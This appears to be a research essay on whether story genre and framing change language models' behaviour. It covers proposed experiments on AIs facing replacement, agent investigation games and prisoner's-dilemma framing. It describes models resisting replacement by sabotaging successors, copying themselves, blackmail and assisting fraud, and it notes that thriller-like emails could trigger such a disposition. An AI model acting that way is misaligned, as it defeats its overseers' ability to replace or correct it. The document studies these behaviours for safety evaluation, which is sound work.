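The researcher describes a present-day AI that learns that a newer model with different values will replace it. The description uses either dramatic language, as in a science-fiction story, or mundane language. The researcher then asks the model either to write a science-fiction story about the situation or to predict realistically what will happen. Coders count how often the AI misbehaves, for example by sabotaging the replacement or copying itself elsewhere. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

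| | Dramatic language | Mundane language |
|---|---|---|
| Write a science-fiction story | 80% | 60% |
| Predict what will happen | 35% | 15% |

These figures fit all three of Keavney's predictions. He expected more misconduct in the science-fiction stories than in the realistic predictions (an average of 70% versus 25%). This would be the least informative result, because it would show only that the model knows the trope and can use it in a present-day setting. He also expected dramatic language to increase misconduct in the science-fiction stories (80% versus 60%), which would show that wording alone can strengthen the trope.

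Finally, he predicted that dramatic language would increase misconduct even when the model was trying to predict realistically (35% against 15%). He thought this would be the strongest evidence the experiment could provide, because nobody would have asked for fiction. If two descriptions contain the same facts, a careful forecaster should give the same forecast for both. If a model's forecasts differ, a pattern from stories is apparently influencing its predictions about reality.

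Now that Anthropic has published its blackmail experiment, a model may predict blackmail because it has read about real models doing it. This comparison also avoids that problem. Such knowledge would raise the rate for both kinds of language, so it wouldn't explain a difference between them.

A commenter on the proposal found the distinction between the two instructions unclear. A prediction about an invented AI still describes what a character does, and a model may treat a dramatic description as a request for drama, whatever the instructions say. Asking for a probability instead of a narrative would reduce this problem.

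Keavney acknowledged that responses to a hypothetical scenario couldn't settle the matter. A natural extension would add a third row to the table, in which the model works as the company's agent and reads about the replacement in dramatic or mundane emails, similar to the paired dramatic and plain criterion tasks suggested earlier. If dramatic language raised misconduct in the stories and the predictions but not in the agent's work, genre would affect the model's writing about AIs much more than its actions.

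### One investigation in three settings

*The Story Shapes the Agent* changed the story around a fixed task and recorded what agents did. Across three games, the agent was a student tracing the source of a disease on a tropical island, a support engineer dealing with a computer fault, and a detective investigating a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion. Each game had four stages, in which the agent categorised the problem, identified it, traced it and resolved it. The agent could use each document, character or test only once per stage. Between stages, the researchers cleared its context and passed on only its last answer, so that early luck couldn't build up.

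The researchers also gave each agent one of ten personas, each described in about 80 words. For example, one persona prefers to learn through conversation, and another by doing and testing. Three models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o and GPT-OSS-120B) played seven scenarios in each game with every persona, three times each, for a total of 1,890 sessions.

The setting made a large difference to how agents investigated. These are the averages for GPT-4o, which spent its remaining actions on moving around:

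| Share of actions | Disease | Computer fault | Theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading documents | 24% | 58% | 39% |
| Talking to characters | 29% | 6% | 18% |
| Running tests | 6% | 7% | 19% |

The other two models also read most when dealing with the computer fault, talked most when tracing the disease and tested most when investigating the theft. The researchers call these habits narrative priors and think they come from the training text, where doctors consult people, engineers read documentation and detectives examine evidence.

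To compare the influence of the story with that of the persona, they used eta squared (η²), the share of the variation in a score that is associated with one factor:

η² = sum of squares for the factor / total sum of squares

Suppose two personas play two of the games and spend these shares of their actions on reading (the figures are invented):

| | Disease | Computer fault | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
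| Careful reader | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Sociable learner | 20% | 50% | 35% |
| Average | 25% | 55% | 40% |

The four shares differ from the overall average of 40% by −10, 20, −20 and 10 points, and the squares of these differences add up to 1,000. Replacing each share with the average for its game isolates the effect of the story. The differences become −15, 15, −15 and 15, and their squares add up to 900, so η² for the story is 900/1,000, or 0.9. Using the average for each persona instead gives a sum of 100 and an η² of 0.1, so the story explains nine times as much of the variation as the persona does.

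In the experiment, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. The story also explained more of the variation in the other actions, except for Llama's movement between locations, where the persona mattered slightly more (0.25 against 0.21). These ratios don't measure how much stories matter in general, because they depend on which stories and personas the researchers chose. Personas that differed more would have explained more. When the researchers replaced the personas with orders to spend at least 60% of actions on one activity, GPT-4o usually did more of that activity, but how much more still depended on the game. In the theft game, an order to run more tests had no effect.

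### Did the habits help?

The agents might simply have been adapting to each game, since documents could really be more useful for fixing a computer. The researchers doubt this because an agent that did more of a game's favoured action was often no more successful. The table shows the correlations with success:

| Favoured action | Llama | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading about the computer fault | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
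| Talking about the disease | 0.18 | −0.29 | −0.13 |
| Testing in the theft case | −0.14 | 0.04 | −0.25 |

Reading correlated with success for all three models. The other results are mixed, and two (−0.13 and 0.04) are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even the clear negative correlations don't prove that the habit hurt performance. An agent that hasn't solved the case has to keep questioning people, so failure could be causing the talk. The evidence that the story changes how agents behave is much stronger than the evidence that it makes them perform worse.

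### What carried over between the games

A classifier trained to recognise the ten personas in one game identified them in another game 10.4% of the time, when guessing would give 10%. In four of the six pairings of games, it labelled most agents as the sociable persona, possibly because behaviour in general shifted between games. The personas showed some consistency when the researchers measured each one against the average for its game. The sociable persona's profiles in different games correlated at 0.44, averaged over the three models.

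The researchers thought that a persona carries over between games when its description names concrete actions. To test this, they rewrote the sociable persona for GPT-4o, replacing words such as "conversation" and "discussion" with phrases such as "dialogic sense-making". Its consistency across games fell from 0.22 to 0.01. This drop is weaker evidence than it seems because 0.22 was already low. When the researchers shuffled the persona labels at random, 5% of the correlations were above 0.33. The rewritten description is also hard to understand, which alone could have weakened the persona.

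They repeated the experiment with a persona that likes to cover every source once, and its consistency fell from 0.86 to 0.37. That result is clearer, but elsewhere the paper reports a consistency of about zero for the same persona with GPT-4o and doesn't explain the difference.

Replacing action words such as "read" and "talk" with codes such as ACTION_ALPHA didn't weaken the habits seen in the games. In the disease game, talking rose from 31% to 52% of actions, so the verbs can't have been the source of that habit. This test used only 21 sessions.

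The researchers also built a fourth game, about a kitchen inspection, and predicted beforehand that agents would talk more in it than they did on average in the other three. They did (21% versus 18%), though they still talked less than in the disease game. The prediction was modest, but its success suggests that someone who knows a setting's stereotypes can anticipate some of an agent's habits.

These findings apply only partly to resistance to shutdown. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 date from 2024, and newer models may be less affected. Choosing to read a log before talking to a colleague is an investigative habit, not a moral choice. The games also changed the setting and the agent's role, whereas a thriller and a comedy about the ferry scheduler would keep both the same. The study makes it plausible that a story can change what an agent does, but a model could investigate differently in every setting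 and never interfere with its replacement.

### Choices that affect someone else

Experiments with simple games come closer to moral choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Lorè and Heydari's *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) presented this game and three others to models as various kinds of encounter. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues later estimated the rates of cooperation from the published charts, using two of the stories. These are the rates for the prisoner's dilemma, with 300 runs for each figure:

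| Model | Business meeting | Conversation between friends |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |
| Llama 2 | 3% | 91% |

GPT-4 would seem ruthless to someone who saw only the business version and generous to someone who saw only the other. But in a game where cooperating is the best choice whatever the other player does, GPT-4 cooperated every time in both stories. So the story seems to matter most when there is a real conflict of interest, as in a dilemma about replacement.

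These models are several years old, but newer research also finds that wording affects choices. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models from 11 families and found that the effect was widespread but varied greatly between families.

Other experiments found little or no effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had models decide how much to contribute to a common fund, and retold the game as a community project with "members" and "investments". A Llama model contributed 18.7 of its 20 tokens in the original version and 18.8 in the retelling. OpenAI's o1-mini gave moderately more in the retelling but still tended to free-ride. The researchers ran the retelling only once, so these figures are rough.

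*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (2026) reports a better-supported null result. One framing of a negotiation produced a named protagonist in 79.9% of cases, compared with 43.5% for the other, so the framing changed what the agents wrote. The win rates were 13.5% and 14.9%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The experiment was large enough to have probably detected an effect of about $5.66 per game. A researcher who had read only the agents' words would have wrongly expected their results to differ.

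A change of story can therefore reverse a model's choices, alter them slightly or have no detectable effect. A study of shutdown stories has to measure the effect separately for each model, because one correction for genre may not suit them all.

### Stable and genre-dependent goals

A goal that appears in every genre is better evidence of a disposition than one that appears in a single genre. If the ferry scheduler in a model's stories changes the forbidden setting in the thriller, the comedy, the children's tale and the handover log, the conventions of thrillers can't be the reason. The test is stronger when the genres have different conventions. Children's tales usually reward patience and honesty, so secret sabotage is more surprising there than in a spy story.

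Even if the AI character resists shutdown in every genre, that doesn't prove the model would. The idea that AIs resist being switched off may be so common that it has spread to every genre, or the model may tend to write protagonists who take charge. Testing these explanations requires the other controls, and a researcher can combine controls by telling the bookkeeper's story in the same four genres.

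When resistance appears only in thrillers, the simplest explanation is the genre. But it could also reflect a conditional disposition, a tendency that appears only in certain circumstances. For example, a person who is patient with everyone except other drivers does have a bad temper behind the wheel, but friends who have never seen them drive won't know about it.

An average over genres hides this difference. The figures below are invented and show how often the AI resists replacement:

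| | Thriller | Comedy | Children's tale | Handover log | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Model B | 77% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 20% |

Suppose these rates carried over to the models' work as agents, and each model faced replacement 1,000 times. If 10 of those situations unfolded like thrillers and the rest were as plain as a handover log, Model A would resist about 200 times and Model B about 8. If half unfolded like thrillers, Model A would still resist about 200 times, but Model B would resist about 385 times. The 20% average would be accurate for Model A in both cases but far off for Model B. A company therefore has to know what kinds of situation Model B will meet to forecast what it will do.

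Few replacements would read like thrillers, but some agents will face situations that do. Fraud and whistleblowing are common in thrillers, and Lynch and colleagues reported models assisting fraud and coaching whistleblowers in simulated work. Anyone who learned that Model B resists replacement only in thrillers could also create such a situation on purpose by sending it emails that read like one. Model B's eight acts of resistance could also be more serious than Model A's 200 if they happened during real emergencies.

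Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues offer a score that would distinguish the two models. It compares the two genres in which a model's behaviour differs most:

R = 1 − D(p, q) / ln 2

Here p and q are the model's distributions of choices in those two genres, and D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution is from the average of the two. R is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. Model A scores 1. Model B scores about 0.43 on the thriller and the handover log, the two genres where its choices differ most. GPT-4 in the prisoner's dilemma would score about 0.05 on the two stories in the earlier table.

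A high score doesn't mean a model is safe, because a model that resisted replacement every time would also score 1. GPT-3.5 looked more consistent than GPT-4 in the games largely because it seldom cooperated in either story. Reports should therefore give the rate for each genre alongside the score.

Consistency can also mean that models keep the same ranking across genres even though their rates change. Suppose Model C resists in 60% of thrillers and 12% of handover logs, while Model D resists in 30% and 4%. Both models' rates change with genre, but Model C resists more in each. That might be enough for a prediction test. The researcher could use two scores for each model, its rate in the plainest genre and how much that rate rises in thrillers. The plain rate might predict misconduct in ordinary tasks, and the increase might predict how much worse the model gets in dramatic ones.

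### Can genre and dilemma be separated?

The main objection to this method is that readers use genre to work out what is at stake. In a thriller, "a new system will take its place" probably means that someone will destroy the old one. In a comedy, the old system might just get a different job. A model that resists more in the thriller could therefore be responding sensibly to a worse threat, because changing the genre also changed the dilemma.

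The evidence supports part of this objection. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat the point of view as a cue to the social situation, which would help explain why their verdicts changed so often. Setting the prisoner's dilemma in a conversation between friends implies that the players care about each other and will meet again. The stated payoffs are the same as in the business meeting, but a player who values the friendship has more to lose by betraying a friend.

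But misunderstanding the payoffs can't explain every effect of a story. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) had OpenAI's o3 choose between gambles in military stories. The model calculated the expected values correctly about 85% of the time, but the story still influenced its choices. The result answers only part of the objection, because the model could have inferred stakes that weren't in the calculation, such as the soldiers' lives.

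The best reply is to measure what the model infers. After each story, the researcher can ask the same model, in a new conversation, to read the opening and say whether the company will delete the old system. Suppose the AI resists in 60% of thrillers and 20% of handover logs, and the answers divide the stories like this (all the figures are invented):

| | Share of openings read as deletion | Resistance if read as deletion | Resistance otherwise | Overall resistance |
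|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thriller | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Handover log | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |

The overall gap is 40 points, but it is only 10 points both among stories where the model expected deletion and among those where it didn't. Most of the apparent effect of genre therefore comes from what the model inferred about the old system's fate. The remaining 10 points could come from thriller conventions or from other inferences, such as whether anyone is watching.

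The stories in each group may differ in other ways too, so it would be better to state in the text what will happen to the old system. Every version in one set of stories could include the sentence "The company will keep a working copy of the old system," and every version in a second set could include "The company will delete the old system." If the gap between genres shrinks when the text states what will happen, inferred stakes were responsible for part of it. Adding more such sentences would leave less to infer, but it would also make the thriller read less like a thriller, so the researcher can't fix every inference without losing the genre.

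A forecaster does not need to separate the effects of genre from those of the stakes a model infers, because an agent that reads a dramatic email may draw the same conclusions about its fate as a model that reads a thriller. A company that wants to prevent its model from resisting has more reason to separate them. If the model resists because it expects to be deleted, a clear statement that the company will keep a copy might be enough to prevent the resistance.
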